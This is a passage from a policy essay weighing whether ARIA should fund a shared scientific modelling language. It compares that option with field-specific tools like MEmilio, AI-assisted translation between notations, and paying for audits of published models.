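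The best argument for public money is that a shared modelling language is a public good. One team's use of it doesn't stop another's, and each extra user makes it more valuable to the rest. No single hospital or water company gains enough to pay for it, and a firm that built one would be tempted to lock its customers in. Translating directly between the notations of ten fields takes 45 translators, one for each pair, while translating through a common language takes only ten. At an American Institute of Mathematics workshop on global health, participants considered whether many of the difficulties of joint modelling come from incompatible formal structures as well as from terminology. Researchers often have to reconcile the assumptions of different models by hand. Uhrmacher, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *Context, Composition, Automation, and Communication*, also count reuse and composition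 among the open challenges in simulation.

However, most modellers rarely need to combine models from ten fields. *MEmilio* describes epidemic software that combines models of individuals, regions and whole populations, built to overcome the fragmentation of tools within one field. Researchers have used its parts to study when to lift restrictions during a vaccination campaign, how to test commuters, and how infections show up in waste water. Epidemiologists could get much of what they want from a tool like this without waiting for a modelling language that can also describe power stations.

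AI also weakens the economic case for a shared language. If an agent can rewrite 16,000 lines of code, it can probably translate a model into another notation on request, and the 45 pairs stop being a problem. Somebody would still need to check that the translation means the same as the original, and exact semantics make that check possible. A small common core used for checking might therefore provide most of the benefit, even if nearly everyone kept using the notation they learned as students.

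Some direct spending looks like better value than either. Tiwari's auditors took about a week to rebuild each published model, so £32m would pay for almost 15,000 such checks. Many of the faults they found were missing numbers, which a journal could prevent at almost no cost by refusing to publish a model without the file that produced its figures. In an epidemic, a survey of who meets whom may improve the forecast more than any change of notation. A toolkit becomes the better investment when several groups already have good data and models and are losing time joining them, as the companies in CReDo were.

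Before the programme ends, ARIA could find out how common that situation is. It could pay a few established modelling groups to move a model they already maintain into the new language, make the next year's changes in both versions, and record the hours each version takes. If a group went back to its old code after the payments stopped, that would be a fairly clear sign that it didn't find the new version worth maintaining.
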